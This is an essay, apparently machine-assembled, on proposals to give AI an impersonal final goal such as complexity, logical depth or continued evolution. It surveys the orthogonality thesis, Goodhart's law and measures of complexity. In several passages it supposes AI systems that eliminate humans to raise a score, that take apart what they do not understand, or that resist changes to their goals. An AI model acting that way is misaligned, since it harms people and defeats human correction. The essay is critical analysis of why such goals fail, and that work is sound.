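# Complexity, novelty, empowerment and continued evolution as final goals for AI

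## What an impersonal goal for AI is, and why people propose one

An impersonal goal for AI is one whose score depends on a property of the world, such as its complexity, and not on how any being fares. Researchers, philosophers and entrepreneurs have proposed that very capable AI systems should aim to make the universe more complex, learn as much as possible, keep options open, or keep evolution going. These proposals come from different fields and use different mathematics, but none of them refers to a person or a species. Supporters consider that a strength. Critics answer that a world could score very well even if no one in it were alive or doing well.

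### Final aims and means

An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of filling out a tax return. People have no drive to do this, but they do it because not filing brings trouble that gets in the way of the things they do want. The physicist Tegmark (2017), in *Friendly AI*, describes a girl who wants to be the world's best tennis player, so she builds up her muscles and learns to predict her opponents. If the training stopped helping her win, she would have no reason to continue it, though she would still want to be the best.

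Could a sufficiently intelligent machine have a foolish terminal goal? Bostrom's answer is the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A mind with a great deal of that skill could still care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating digits of pi, or maximizing the number of paperclips. He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold complicated aims, and an intelligent mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also leaves room for objective moral truths, because an agent might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. It is a thesis about which minds are possible, and gives no odds on which ones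 engineers will build. Its practical consequence is that nobody can hand a machine an arbitrary goal and count on its intelligence to correct the choice. (Bostrom adds that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek similar means, such as resources.)

Nobody recommends sand, pi or paperclips as an impersonal goal for AI. Complexity, knowledge and novelty sound far better, partly because people already use them for other purposes, which are easy to confuse with a final goal. An engineer can use novelty as a search method, for example. A program that keeps whatever behaves differently from earlier attempts sometimes finds a solution that a direct search misses, and the engineer then takes the solution and switches the program off. A scientist can use a similar quantity to explain behaviour, by proposing, for instance, that intelligent creatures act to keep many futures open.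 A designer can also make novelty the final goal of a powerful agent, which would pursue it even with nobody left to switch it off. Only this last use is at issue here. Success in the other two is weak evidence that novelty is a good final goal, since a search method only has to find something useful along the way, while a final goal has to lead to a good end state.

### Three motives

People who want an impersonal goal often start by asking whose morality an AI should be given. Moral philosophers have not agreed on a theory. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine an unstoppable genie that will enforce one consistent set of moral principles throughout the universe, forever, and ask which principles to give it. If told to maximize pleasure, the genie might fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating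 a single experience. If told to minimize human suffering, it would probably find a way to kill everyone painlessly. Work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, has not settled the question. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers in the field, opens with the complaint that researchers often leave "human values" unspecified. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that we must always ask for whom a system is aligned and what is sacrificed to align it. Elon Musk has raised the same question in arguing for a curious AI.

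A goal that mentions no one only partly avoids the dispute over whose values an AI should serve. Whoever gives an AI the goal "maximize complexity" has still ranked complexity above health, justice and everything else that people argue about, and has made that choice for everyone.

People also propose impersonal goals because they fear that an AI would make present values permanent. Bostrom points out that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because a later self with different goals would do less for the present ones. He lists exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals to win the trust of others, but in general a mistake in the initial goals could last. People have good reason to think that their present values contain mistakes. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, one commenter gives the example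 of hostility to outsiders, a product of evolution that most participants would drop if they could. Tegmark makes a related point that a human-level mind built by ants to improve their anthills would probably not spend its days on anthills. An open-ended goal such as continued evolution appears to let the moral code change, but the goal itself would still be fixed, and an agent that held it would have the same reason to protect it from revision.

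The third attraction is that such goals seem possible to define. A programmer can imagine writing a formula for information or entropy, but can hardly imagine writing one for a good life. Bostrom remarks that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to create than one with human-like values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, met such proposals so often that he wrote an essay about them, *Fake Utility Functions*. It describes people who propose an "amazingly simple" utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, as all a superintelligence needs.

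### Tegmark's physics challenge

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) gives the most careful statement of the appeal to physics, though he is sceptical of it. He asks what final goal could stay meaningful for an AI as its understanding grows, and his argument has five steps.

1. Ordinary tasks have clear goals because their context is limited. A chess program has to win the game. A goal for the whole future of the universe would have to rank every possible arrangement of its particles, and most of those arrangements contain no stars, planets or people.
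2. Human words of praise, such as "good", "meaningful" and "happy", go back to the evolution of one species, so nothing guarantees that they have a rigorous definition. Suppose engineers tell an AI to maximize the number of souls that reach heaven, and the AI then discovers that there are no souls. Its goal has become undefined.
3. The only goals one can program today that are sure to survive such discoveries are goals in physical terms alone.
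4. Some physical quantities do qualify. Tegmark names entropy and then lists the share of matter in the form of one organism, "causal entropy" (a stand-in for the number of future opportunities), the AI's ability to predict the future, the computing capacity of the universe, and the amount of consciousness, if a proposed measure called integrated information captures it. None of them is plainly desirable. Maximum entropy, without gravity, means a uniform and unchanging universe. As for consciousness, he asks whether ten billion people in unbearable suffering are really better than nine billion happy ones.
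5. Humans are a historical accident and not the optimal solution to any well-defined physics problem. An AI with a rigorously defined goal could therefore raise its score by eliminating them.

Tegmark concludes that nobody has yet identified a final goal for the universe that is both definable and desirable. Several of the goals that people now propose closely resemble items on his list. Curiosity resembles prediction, keeping options open resembles causal entropy, and continued evolution resembles the share of matter that an organism occupies.

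The last step of Tegmark's argument is the weakest. He asserts that humans are optimal for nothing in physics but does not prove it for each quantity, and one goal on his own list is an exception. If the goal is to maximize the share of matter in human form, human bodies are optimal by definition. But an AI pursuing that goal would make as much human tissue as the available atoms allow, whether or not anyone enjoyed being part of it, so the exception weakens the wording of his conclusion more than its force. For the other quantities, his claim requires only that some other use of the same atoms scores higher than a human being does, and that the AI can find it. Someone who welcomes the replacement of humanity by AI can also reject Tegmark's test, because it ties "desirable" to human survival, but would still have to explain whether the replacements would be well off.

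### Why the maximum is the wrong place to look for what usually works

Advocates can reply that in the world we know, complexity and knowledge accompany good things. Rainforests and cities are complex, and curious societies tend to flourish. But this correlation may not hold once an AI pursues complexity or knowledge as a goal. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control, a principle now called Goodhart's law.

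*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, gives a simple example. Suppose the value of a world is the sum of its happiness, *x*, and its beauty, *y*. Neither can be negative, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Because beauty is hard to measure, an optimizer is told only to raise *x*.

| State of the world | Happiness *x* | Beauty *y* | Value *x* + *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
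| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| *x* raised with the spare resources | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| *x* at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Best possible world | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

At first, value rises with the measure, because the starting state uses only 16 of the 20 units and *x* can increase without lowering *y*. Once the spare units are gone, every further gain in happiness reduces beauty, and the optimizer continues until no beauty is left. The result is worse than the starting state. Neth also shows that maximizing the wrong thing can be better than doing nothing if the starting state is poor enough. From *x* = *y* = 2, the same procedure raises value slightly, from 4 to 4.25.

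The loss of beauty follows from a general result. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove for a broad class of worlds with limited resources that if the optimization converges, every attribute missing from the goal ends at its lowest possible value. An impersonal goal leaves out how each being fares, so the theorem predicts that welfare will end at its lowest possible value where it competes with the goal for the same matter and energy.

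A different failure occurs when search goes beyond the range of cases in which anyone has checked the measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, calls this extremal Goodhart. The measure correlates with what it is meant to track in typical cases, but the correlation breaks down in the unusual cases the optimizer reaches. The danger grows with hard optimization, which is search strong enough to find the world that scores highest on a goal, however strange that world is.

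How much harm comes from optimizing an imperfect measure depends on the kind of error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, selecting for the measure keeps helping almost indefinitely. If very large errors are common enough, the top candidates score highest because of their errors, and further selection gives worse results on the true goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that in such cases even a measure with a correlation of 0.9 to the goal can backfire when one selects more narrowly than about the top half. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove that a measure can be exactly right about every state of the world but one and still be ruinous, because the state it misjudges may be the worst and may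 get the highest score. They leave open how often training would produce such a measure.

All these results apply only if the measure differs from what matters. People who value complexity as a sign of flourishing life accept that difference and have to answer the results, but people who think complexity itself is what matters do not. The disagreement with the second group is about ethics.

### The thesis that human values have no short formula

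The complexity-of-value thesis holds that no short formula could close the gap. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states the thesis in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. According to the thesis, a goal that leads an AI to do right, with no further reference to humans, would have to contain a large amount of information. Despite its name, the thesis does not imply that complexity is valuable.

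Arbital starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, including life, health, happiness, knowledge, beauty, friendship, fair distribution, power, freedom, peace, and "adventure and novelty". Each proposed impersonal goal resembles one or two entries on the list, and an AI pursuing it would trade away all the others. The thesis rests on three claims: these values are many independent facts, no simple principle generates them, and a small omission can destroy most of the value. Arbital's example of the last claim is a description of a life well lived that is complete except that it doesn't require anyone to be conscious to live it.

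The support for this is suggestive but not conclusive. Arbital concedes that no single demonstration rules out every simple proposal. It relies on the fact that most long strings of data cannot be compressed much, which is true of strings picked at random, but human values did not arise that way. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue more formally, calculating how much information about its designer's preferences a fixed, outcome-based goal must carry for a highly capable agent to pursue it safely. The amount grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of fallback outcomes the agent needs in case it can't reach the preferred ones. In their example of an AI that maintains a company's software, the total is impossibly large. Their proof may overstate the difficulty, because it assumes that learning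 the value of one outcome, or of one cluster of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the rest. They also find that an agent under limited optimization pressure can do better than the status quo even with a poor goal.

By Arbital's own criterion, a short specification of what the AI should want would refute the thesis if people could reliably know in advance that it was right, and if a real AI running on it achieved a good part of the possible value. A program that found human values by re-running evolution would not count, since it would need absurd computing power and would create and discard billions of thinking beings. A system that learns its values from people would not count either, because the information comes from the people. The exclusion of learned values has become important. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 essay about OpenAI's GPT-4,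 Matthew Barnett argues that language models already tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person does, so specifying human values is easier than many had feared. He still accepts that the thesis rules out writing those values by hand, and an impersonal goal is a single hand-written formula.

A reader commenting on the Arbital page writes that almost nobody is sure enough of a simple goal to commit to it irrevocably, except perhaps someone with an "extropian complexity-maximizing view". Such a person wants intelligence and order to grow without limit.

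### What to ask of each candidate

Developers do not give current models a formula of this kind. According to Marklund and colleagues, developers derive rewards from people's choices between outputs, a written constitution, or tests such as whether code runs correctly, and they often keep the model close to the version produced by its initial training on text. Cross and colleagues call people's rankings of outputs a partial encoding of human values.

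An impersonal goal would replace that mixture with a single quantity, so everything depends on which quantity is chosen. The first question is whether it is well defined. Two people with the same facts about a world should give it the same score, and the definition should survive a better understanding of physics or of minds. The second is what maximizes the quantity when an agent searches hard and has no other aim to restrain it. The third is whether the highest-scoring world contains any moral patient, a being whose welfare matters for its own sake, and whether the score falls when that being suffers.

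## How complexity is measured, and what scores highest on each measure

Scientists measure complexity in several ways, and which of two things is more complex often depends on the measure. Three strings of a million binary digits illustrate this: a million zeros, the record of a million fair coin flips, and the first million binary digits of pi. Most people would call the zeros simple and the coin flips messy. Pi's digits look as messy as the coin flips, but a short rule generates them all.

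### Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity favour noise

Entropy is the oldest candidate. Physicists group the exact arrangements of a system's particles by how they look on a large scale, and the entropy of an arrangement is *S* = *k* log *W*, where *W* is the number of arrangements in its group and *k* is a constant. Information theorists use a related formula for a source that produces outcomes with probabilities *p*:

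*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Each flip of a fair coin has one bit of entropy, so a million flips have a million bits. A machine that can print only zeros, or only the digits of pi, has zero entropy. But someone who doesn't recognize pi and only counts the ones and zeros in its first million binary digits will estimate about a million bits, because the two digits appear about equally often. The score therefore depends on which source one assumes.

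Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single object and needs no assumption about its source:

*K*(*x*) = min{|*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *x*}

Here |*p*| is the length of a program *p* in bits, and *U* is a fixed general-purpose computer, the reference machine. One line of code prints a million zeros. A few lines, perhaps a thousand bits, compute and print pi. The coin flips have no pattern a program can use, so their shortest program almost certainly contains the whole string, and their score is about a million, roughly a thousand times pi's.

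An agent could maximize Kolmogorov complexity without ingenuity, by filling every memory, and as much other matter as possible, with noise. Because short programs are scarce, fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits, and almost any random string comes within a few bits of the maximum. The physicist Bennett notes in *Complexity in the Universe* that organized objects typically contain less information than random strings of the same length, because they have to function. On his account, the information in a genome reflects how much the need to survive leaves undecided. A disordered heap of a body's atoms would therefore score higher than the body, so living things would be an obstacle to the agent.

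Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) point out in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* that random objects also maximize all the usual versions of entropy. They want a measure that is low for both simple and random objects, and high only for those in between.

### Logical depth counts the work behind an object

Bennett's proposal is logical depth. A fossil or a book contains evidence of a long history, and he wants to measure the length of that history in steps of computation. If the shortest program for an object is its most plausible explanation, then the running time of that program is the number of steps in its most plausible history. A program a few bits longer may run much faster, so the definition allows a margin of *s* bits. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, use a version equivalent to this:

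*D*ₛ(*x*) = min{*T*(*p*) : *U*(*p*) = *x* and |*p*| ≤ *K*(*x*) + *s*}

*T*(*p*) is the number of steps that *p* runs before it stops. The zeros are shallow, because a short program prints them at full speed. The coin flips are shallow too, because their shortest program just copies out the string. A program that copies out pi would also be fast, but it is some 999,000 bits longer than the shortest one, far outside any sensible margin. Short programs for pi have to calculate the digits, so pi is deeper than both other strings, as far as anyone knows. Vidal and Delahaye, who base an ethics on logical depth in *Universal Ethics*, state that pi's digits are deep. Bennett says that a stretch of pi may be deep, but that this is unproven, since a program both short and fast might exist.

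Pi's lead is also modest. A laptop calculates a million digits of pi in about a second. If every near-shortest program for some other string took ten years to run on the same laptop, that string would be about three hundred million times as deep.

Bennett expects any good measure of organized complexity to obey a slow growth law. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* (2012), he states the law for depth: a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process is unlikely to do so. His example is a flask of sterile broth. A single bacterium dropped into the broth soon fills the flask with bacteria, but the broth will not quickly produce bacteria without one. The second law of thermodynamics would allow sterile broth to do this, so something else must explain why we never see it. The growth from a single bacterium doesn't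 break the slow growth law, because one bacterium is already almost as deep as a flask full of its descendants.

The proof joins two programs. Bennett calls an object deep if every fast program for it is compressible, meaning that the program contains padding or unexplained assumptions. Suppose *x* is shallow, so it has a fast program that can hardly be compressed, and suppose a short, fast routine turns *x* into *y*. The program followed by the routine is a fast program for *y*. If this joint program could be compressed a great deal, so could the program for *x* inside it, which contradicts the assumption. So *y* is also shallow. If the routine flips coins, the record of the flips is almost always incompressible, and the argument still holds except with small probability.

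Bennett uses the law to reject a rival measure, the amount of information that distant parts of an object share. Smashing a pane of glass with a hammer instantly creates many matching fracture surfaces, and therefore a lot of shared information.

An agent maximizing depth would run the longest computation it could and keep the result, because the law limits the depth it can add to roughly the number of steps it computes. The definition doesn't restrict what the computation is about. Copies would add almost nothing, since Bennett shows that replicating a string barely changes its depth. Even a small remnant can hold most of the score, so a planet with only litter on it could score close to a planet with people on it. Bennett describes finding the pull-tab of a beer can on the ground outside a hotel, and argues that it probably made the ground nearly as deep as the civilization that produced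 the beer. When a listener asked whether the tab was really as complex as the civilization, he said it depended on how much of the world's history was needed to make beer cans.

In theory, far deeper strings exist. Bennett describes a program that simulates every computation of fewer than 2^*N* steps and prints the first *N*-bit string that those computations are very unlikely to produce. Its output is 2^*N* steps deep by construction. But the program's running time is doubly exponential in *N*, which he calls "utterly nonphysical".

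### No agent can compute its own score

Neither Kolmogorov complexity nor logical depth is computable. Suppose a program could compute *K* for any string. Then another program, perhaps ten thousand bits long, could use it to search all strings in order and print the first with *K* above a million. That program would be a ten-thousand-bit description of a string that has no description shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. The practical obstacle is that some shorter program may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever stop and print the string. Depth has the same problem because it depends on near-shortest programs.

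An agent would need an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity to act on. The usual estimate is the size of a file after a standard program such as gzip compresses it, which can overestimate the complexity but not underestimate it. gzip finds no pattern in pi, so it gives about a million bits, the same as for the coin flips and about a thousand times too high. An agent that maximized compressed file size could therefore get the highest score by printing pi.

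Depth is even harder to measure, and Aaronson and colleagues knew of no efficient way to approximate it. According to Bennett, proving that an object is deep takes exponential effort, and proving that one is shallow is impossible. An agent could record how long it had computed, but under the slow growth law that figure is only an upper limit on the depth it had added, and an idle loop raises the figure as much as useful work does. Bennett also observes that whatever we do not fully understand looks more random and less deep than it is, so an agent maximizing depth would tend to undervalue anything it had not yet understood, and might take it apart for materials.

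*Feasible Depth* (Doty and Moser, 2007) replaces the general-purpose computer with weaker ones. Its two versions of depth, defined for infinite sequences, still make trivial and random sequences shallow and still obey a slow growth law, but someone has to choose how weak the machine should be. The statistician Cosma Shalizi is more critical of the whole approach, writing in his notebook *Complexity Measures* that authors mention Kolmogorov complexity as an act of homage and then set it aside as "useless for any practical application".

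### Effective complexity counts only the regularities

Gell-Mann and Lloyd define effective complexity as the length of a highly compressed description of an object's regularities, leaving out whatever is random or incidental. Ay and colleagues made this exact. Think of a probability distribution *Q* as a theory of where the string *x* came from. *K*(*Q*) is the length of the theory, and its entropy *H*(*Q*) is the randomness that it leaves unexplained. Then

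*E*(*x*) = min{*K*(*Q*) : *x* is typical of *Q*, and *K*(*Q*) + *H*(*Q*) ≤ *K*(*x*) + Δ}

where Δ is a small margin. In words, effective complexity is the length of the simplest good theory of the string.

For the coin flips, that theory is "any string of a million bits, all equally likely". It has to specify only the length, which takes about 20 bits plus some fixed overhead, so the coin flips fall from the top of the ranking to near the bottom. The zeros remain simple. For pi, the theory is the program that computes it, which is at most about a thousand bits long, so pi is simple too, however long the program runs. *Simplicity and Complexity* (Gell-Mann, 2001) describes a similar case in physics. The energy levels of atomic nuclei seem to follow from a few simple laws, but the best computers of the day could not do the calculations, so the levels have very little effective complexity and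 a great deal of logical depth.

Sophistication, an idea that goes back to Kolmogorov, is almost the same quantity but uses a set of strings instead of the distribution. Aaronson and colleagues note that a slightly larger margin can cut the sophistication of some strings from nearly their full length to almost nothing. A modified version fixes this by adding the margin to the score before minimizing.

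Ay and colleagues prove that at every length, some strings have an effective complexity close to that length. They also prove that, apart from some irregular cases, any string whose effective complexity passes quite a low threshold must be astronomically deep. By the slow growth law, no agent could expect to build such a string from simple materials in any feasible time. Such a string would not arise naturally either. Aaronson and colleagues show that a short program with random inputs almost never produces a highly sophisticated string, because the program itself is a short theory, and its output is a typical case of that theory. They conclude that sophistication never becomes large in a cup of coffee or similar physical systems.

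Gell-Mann, however, calls the United States tax code and Japanese culture complex, and traces most of the effective complexity around us to "frozen accidents", chance events with lasting effects. The two views are compatible because he lets the observer decide what counts as a regularity. In lectures he used to show three neckties, one striped, one more intricate and one painted by hand, and rank them by their patterns, ignoring the soup stains. He adds that a dry cleaner would care about the stains and might treat the pattern as incidental. Ay and colleagues allow for such choices by restricting which theories are acceptable, and prove that adding a constraint can never lower the score. A physicist who insists that a theory explain the value of a constant of nature will tend to find the universe more complex than a colleague who treats that value as chance. An AI told to maximize effective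 complexity would therefore first need a list of the features that matter, and writing that list brings back the disagreement over values that an impersonal goal was meant to avoid.

### Energy rate density ignores computation

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson measures complexity by energy rate density, which is the energy flowing through a system per second divided by its mass. This is much easier to calculate than depth. The Sun releases about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, and a 70-kilogram person who gives off 100 watts scores about 1.4, which puts life well above stars. But a 60-watt light bulb that weighs 30 grams scores 2,000. An agent maximizing this quantity would build lightweight objects that use energy as fast as possible, until it ran out of fuel.

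The three strings get identical scores when the same device stores them, because their contents don't affect the measure. Vidal and Delahaye object that the measure gives a painting no complexity, since no energy flows through it. They add that a modern microprocessor does about a million times as many operations per unit of energy as a computer of forty years earlier, an improvement the measure does not capture. They are arguing for a rival measure, but the light bulb example supports their objection.

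### The coffee automaton

Aaronson and colleagues applied a measure of complexity to a simulated cup of coffee with cream. The cup is easy to describe when the cream sits on top of the coffee and when the two have fully mixed, but harder to describe in between, when there are tendrils and swirls. Entropy rises throughout, but complexity should rise and then fall.

Their cup is a square grid that starts with a cream particle in each cell of the top half and a coffee particle in each cell of the bottom half. In the interacting version, each cell holds one particle, and at each step the program swaps a cream particle with a neighbouring coffee particle. In the non-interacting version, every cream particle moves randomly at each step, and any number can share a cell. To estimate entropy, they compressed the full grid with gzip. To estimate complexity, they first blurred the grid by averaging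 each cell with its neighbours, sorted the averages into three bands (mostly coffee, mixed, mostly cream), and compressed the result. They call this measure apparent complexity. They had also tried an algorithm that estimates sophistication more directly, but its output was noisy and showed no trend.

In both versions of the cup, entropy increased while complexity rose and then fell, as expected. Peak complexity grew in proportion to the width of the grid, and the time to reach the peak grew with the number of cells.

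The hump in the non-interacting cup was an artefact. Where cream shades smoothly into coffee, some row of cells lies on the border between two bands, and tiny random fluctuations push its cells to one side or the other. The resulting speckle makes the gzip file larger but reflects no real structure. Aaronson and colleagues therefore used seven bands instead of three, and moved any cell within one band of its row's majority value to that value. The hump in the non-interacting cup then flattened out, while the curve for the interacting cup still rose and fell, with more noise.

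A mathematical argument supports the correction. In the non-interacting cup each particle wanders independently, so the expected amount of cream depends only on the row and the time. With enough blurring, the picture almost always matches that expectation, which can be calculated from the size of the grid and the number of steps. The blurred picture's Kolmogorov complexity therefore never becomes large. The evidence for the interacting cup comes only from simulations, and because gzip can only overestimate Kolmogorov complexity, they cannot prove that the complexity in the middle of the process is real. If the measure its designers chose can overrate such a simple system, an agent searching for high scores would probably find many more such errors.

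Even a perfect version of apparent complexity would have an unattractive maximum, which is noise in patches just large enough for the measure to register. If the million coin flips are arranged as a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 dots, blurring over squares of ten by ten dots turns it an almost even grey, which scores very low. If each flip instead colours a whole ten-by-ten square, the picture has room for only 10,000 flips, but they survive the blurring and score about 10,000 bits.

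### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

| Measure | Zeros | Coin flips | Pi | What scores highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the source | 0 | 1,000,000 bits | 0, or about 1,000,000 if one only counts digits | Noise |
| Kolmogorov complexity | Very low | About 1,000,000 bits | About 1,000 bits | Noise |
| Logical depth | Time to print | Time to print | Probably longer | The stored result of the longest possible computation |
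| Effective complexity | Very low | About 20 bits plus overhead | At most about 1,000 bits | Rare strings that no feasible process can build |
| Apparent complexity | Very low | Very low | Very low | Noise in large patches |
| Energy rate density | Same | Same | Same | Light objects that use energy very fast |

The reference machine can change the ranking too. At a talk by Bennett, a listener imagined a computer that prints the human genome whenever someone presses "H", which would give the genome almost no Kolmogorov complexity on that machine. Likewise, the million coin flips would rank below pi on a machine that had them built in. Bennett replied that nobody could fairly call such a computer simple, and that switching machines changes *K* by at most a fixed amount. This answer works well for very large objects, whose scores are much larger than the fixed amount, but less well for depth,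 because one machine may need the square of the time that another needs. In his answer about the beer can, Bennett added that the gap in depth between civilization and the pull-tab may be greater on a machine that does one thing at a time than on one that simulates everything in parallel.

When a process is most complex also depends on the measure. The coffee cup's apparent complexity falls as the liquids mix, but depth can keep increasing even while a state looks uniform. *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend* (Bennett, 2018) describes a simple deterministic automaton that keeps gaining depth for as long as its actual history is the best explanation of its present state. It becomes shallow only after a time exponential in its size, when just stating the number of steps takes as many bits as copying out the state.

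Another proposal, light-cone complexity, scores a process by how much information its past carries about its future, so we cannot use it to rank the three strings unless we know how they arose. Aaronson and colleagues point out that it gives a high score to fully mixed coffee in which only one particle moves at a time, because the past and the future then contain nearly the same random pattern. An agent maximizing light-cone complexity could generate a large random pattern and then keep it almost unchanged.

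## Organized complexity as a value and as an objective for AI

Logical depth measures how much computation it takes to produce an object. Bennett (2013) asked in *Computation and Civilization* whether the theory of computation could show, without putting humans at the centre, what a civilization ought to foster and preserve. Vidal and Delahaye think it can. Their theory, universal ethics, treats organized complexity as good in itself, and they measure this complexity by logical depth.

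### A value that any intelligence could adopt

Vidal and Delahaye want an ethics for every agent that makes value judgments, including people, companies, robots, programs and extraterrestrials. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is not universal in their sense, because it covers only humans and would not help guide an artificial agent in a virtual world. They add that we could not use an ethics confined to humans to decide whether it would be wrong to annihilate a newly found planet full of life, or to explain why a symphony has value in itself.

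In all these cases, they answer that an object is worth more the harder it would be to rebuild. Living things, books, scientific theories and cities all took a great deal of work to produce, so all deserve protection. Because depth is a mathematical quantity, an object can have value even if nobody ever reads, uses or enjoys it. But being able to apply a standard is different from having a reason to adopt it. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, an extraterrestrial could estimate depth very well and still care only about paperclips.

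The theory has three imperatives: preserve organized complexity, augment it, and recursively promote whatever preserves and augments it. A composer who writes a new piece augments complexity. Recording the piece makes its loss less likely, founding a library protects the recording, and supporting a government that funds libraries protects the library. A library's security system has little depth of its own but has value because of what it guards. Vidal and Delahaye admit that such indirect effects make value harder to assess in practice.

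Philosophers had already proposed related values. G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts, and called such wholes organic unities. Robert Nozick, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), identified intrinsic value with the degree of organic unity, which is greatest when highly varied material is tightly unified. Luciano Floridi's information ethics gives every informational object, living or not, at least a minimal claim to persist and flourish. Vidal and Delahaye consider meaningful information too hard to define, and prefer depth because its definition does not refer to minds. Depth also differs from organic unity because the result of a long, pointless search can be very deep without forming a whole.

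### Five ways to add up depth

An agent that wants more organized complexity has to know how to combine the depths of different things. Vidal and Delahaye list five possible goals: maximize the depth of everything taken as a whole, the sum of the separate depths, the smallest of them, the largest, or their product.

Suppose libraries A and B hold identical books and each has a depth of 100 units of computing time, while C holds different books and has a depth of 20. If A's books don't help to produce C's, a computer that does one thing at a time needs 120 units to produce all three collections, because copying A to get B takes almost no time. The table gives the scores now, after a fire that empties B, and after a librarian throws out C's books to make room for copies of A's.

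| Goal: maximize the … | Now | B burns | C becomes a copy of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 120 | 120 | 100 |
| Sum | 220 | 120 | 300 |
| Minimum | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Maximum | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Product | 200,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Replacing C's stock destroys the only copies of its books, yet it is a great improvement by three of the five goals. An agent maximizing the whole would keep C's books but would not mind the fire at B. An agent maximizing the largest depth would not mind if B and C both burned.

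Vidal and Delahaye do not choose among the five goals. They reply that the same question arises for any measurable value, including happiness. This is true, but happiness is already divided among the beings who feel it, while depth has no such natural division. They allow the components to be humans, countries, celestial bodies or galaxies, and most of the scores depend on that choice. If the three libraries count as a single component, the sum falls from 220 to 120 even though their contents are unchanged.

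The depth of the whole is not straightforward either. In *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, Bédard (2020) studies a version of depth that converts huge running times into numbers comparable to program lengths. He proves that, apart from small errors, the depth of a pair (*x*, *y*) in this version is the larger of the depth of *x* and the depth of *y* for someone who already has *x*. If the libraries' depths were measured this way, the whole would have a depth of 100 and C would add nothing.

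### The book, the species, the genius and the blockchain

Vidal and Delahaye test their theory on examples, and it does best with books. Most people would agree with it that destroying one of a hundred copies is less serious than destroying the last one, because the lost copy is easy to replace. They point out that someone who would rather read an airport novel than one by a Nobel laureate might still save the laureate's if only one copy of each were left. This is some evidence that people value depth, but that person might just be thinking of future readers.

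They apply the same reasoning to animals. A member of an endangered species carries complexity that nobody could recover if the species disappeared, so it deserves more care than a member of a species with millions. Conservationists often make the same judgment. But the rule doesn't depend on how well the animal fares, and it gives little value to one more animal of a common species unless we count each animal's depth separately. It also favours some harmful rare organisms. The smallpox virus, for example, now exists only in laboratory stocks, so it would be a strong candidate for protection unless its effects on other complex things outweigh its own depth.

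The case of the genius is harder, because a strict application of the theory would at first sight value a genius above an average person, as Vidal and Delahaye concede. They reply that we generally assume all human lives to be equal, that denying this would create serious social and political difficulties, and that equal rights seem most compatible with democracy and therefore with "global social efficiency". This reply does not derive equal rights from depth. The assumption that lives are equal belongs to the ordinary morality that the theory was meant to explain. If equality is justified by efficiency, it is only an instrumental goal, which an agent should drop if inequality produced more complexity.

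They accept that consequence when they discuss politics. If totalitarian societies proved better at preserving and creating organized complexity, they write, such societies "should be preferred". They believe democracies do better, because democracies favour diversity, art and science. That may be true of human societies, but a powerful AI might not need free citizens to create complexity. They treat happiness similarly, as something that helps people survive and build, not as the foundation of their ethics.

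Their most revealing example is Bitcoin. They say that its blockchain, the public record of all transactions, has great logical depth, and that this links depth with intrinsic value in practice. They are probably right about the depth. To add a block of transactions, computers called miners try numbers until the scrambled version of the block meets a set target. A program that outputs the blockchain can leave out the winning numbers and search for them again, which makes the program shorter but enormously slower. The search is useful because it makes the record hard to forge, but the depth doesn't depend on that use. The record would keep getting deeper even if everyone stopped trading and miners went on adding empty blocks.

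### A rival theory of complexity

Solis (2022), in *Complex-Information Ethics Theory*, agrees that complexity is good but rejects depth as the test for it. He objects, among other things, that depth depends on where we draw the boundary of the computation. A microprocessor is deep only if we count the history of the people who designed it, and then every artefact seems more complex than its maker. Vidal and Delahaye recognize a related difficulty, since the history of a human being could begin at birth, at the parents' birth or at the origin of the universe. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) objects that some highly organized objects have low depth because their organization lies in a long description rather than a long computation.

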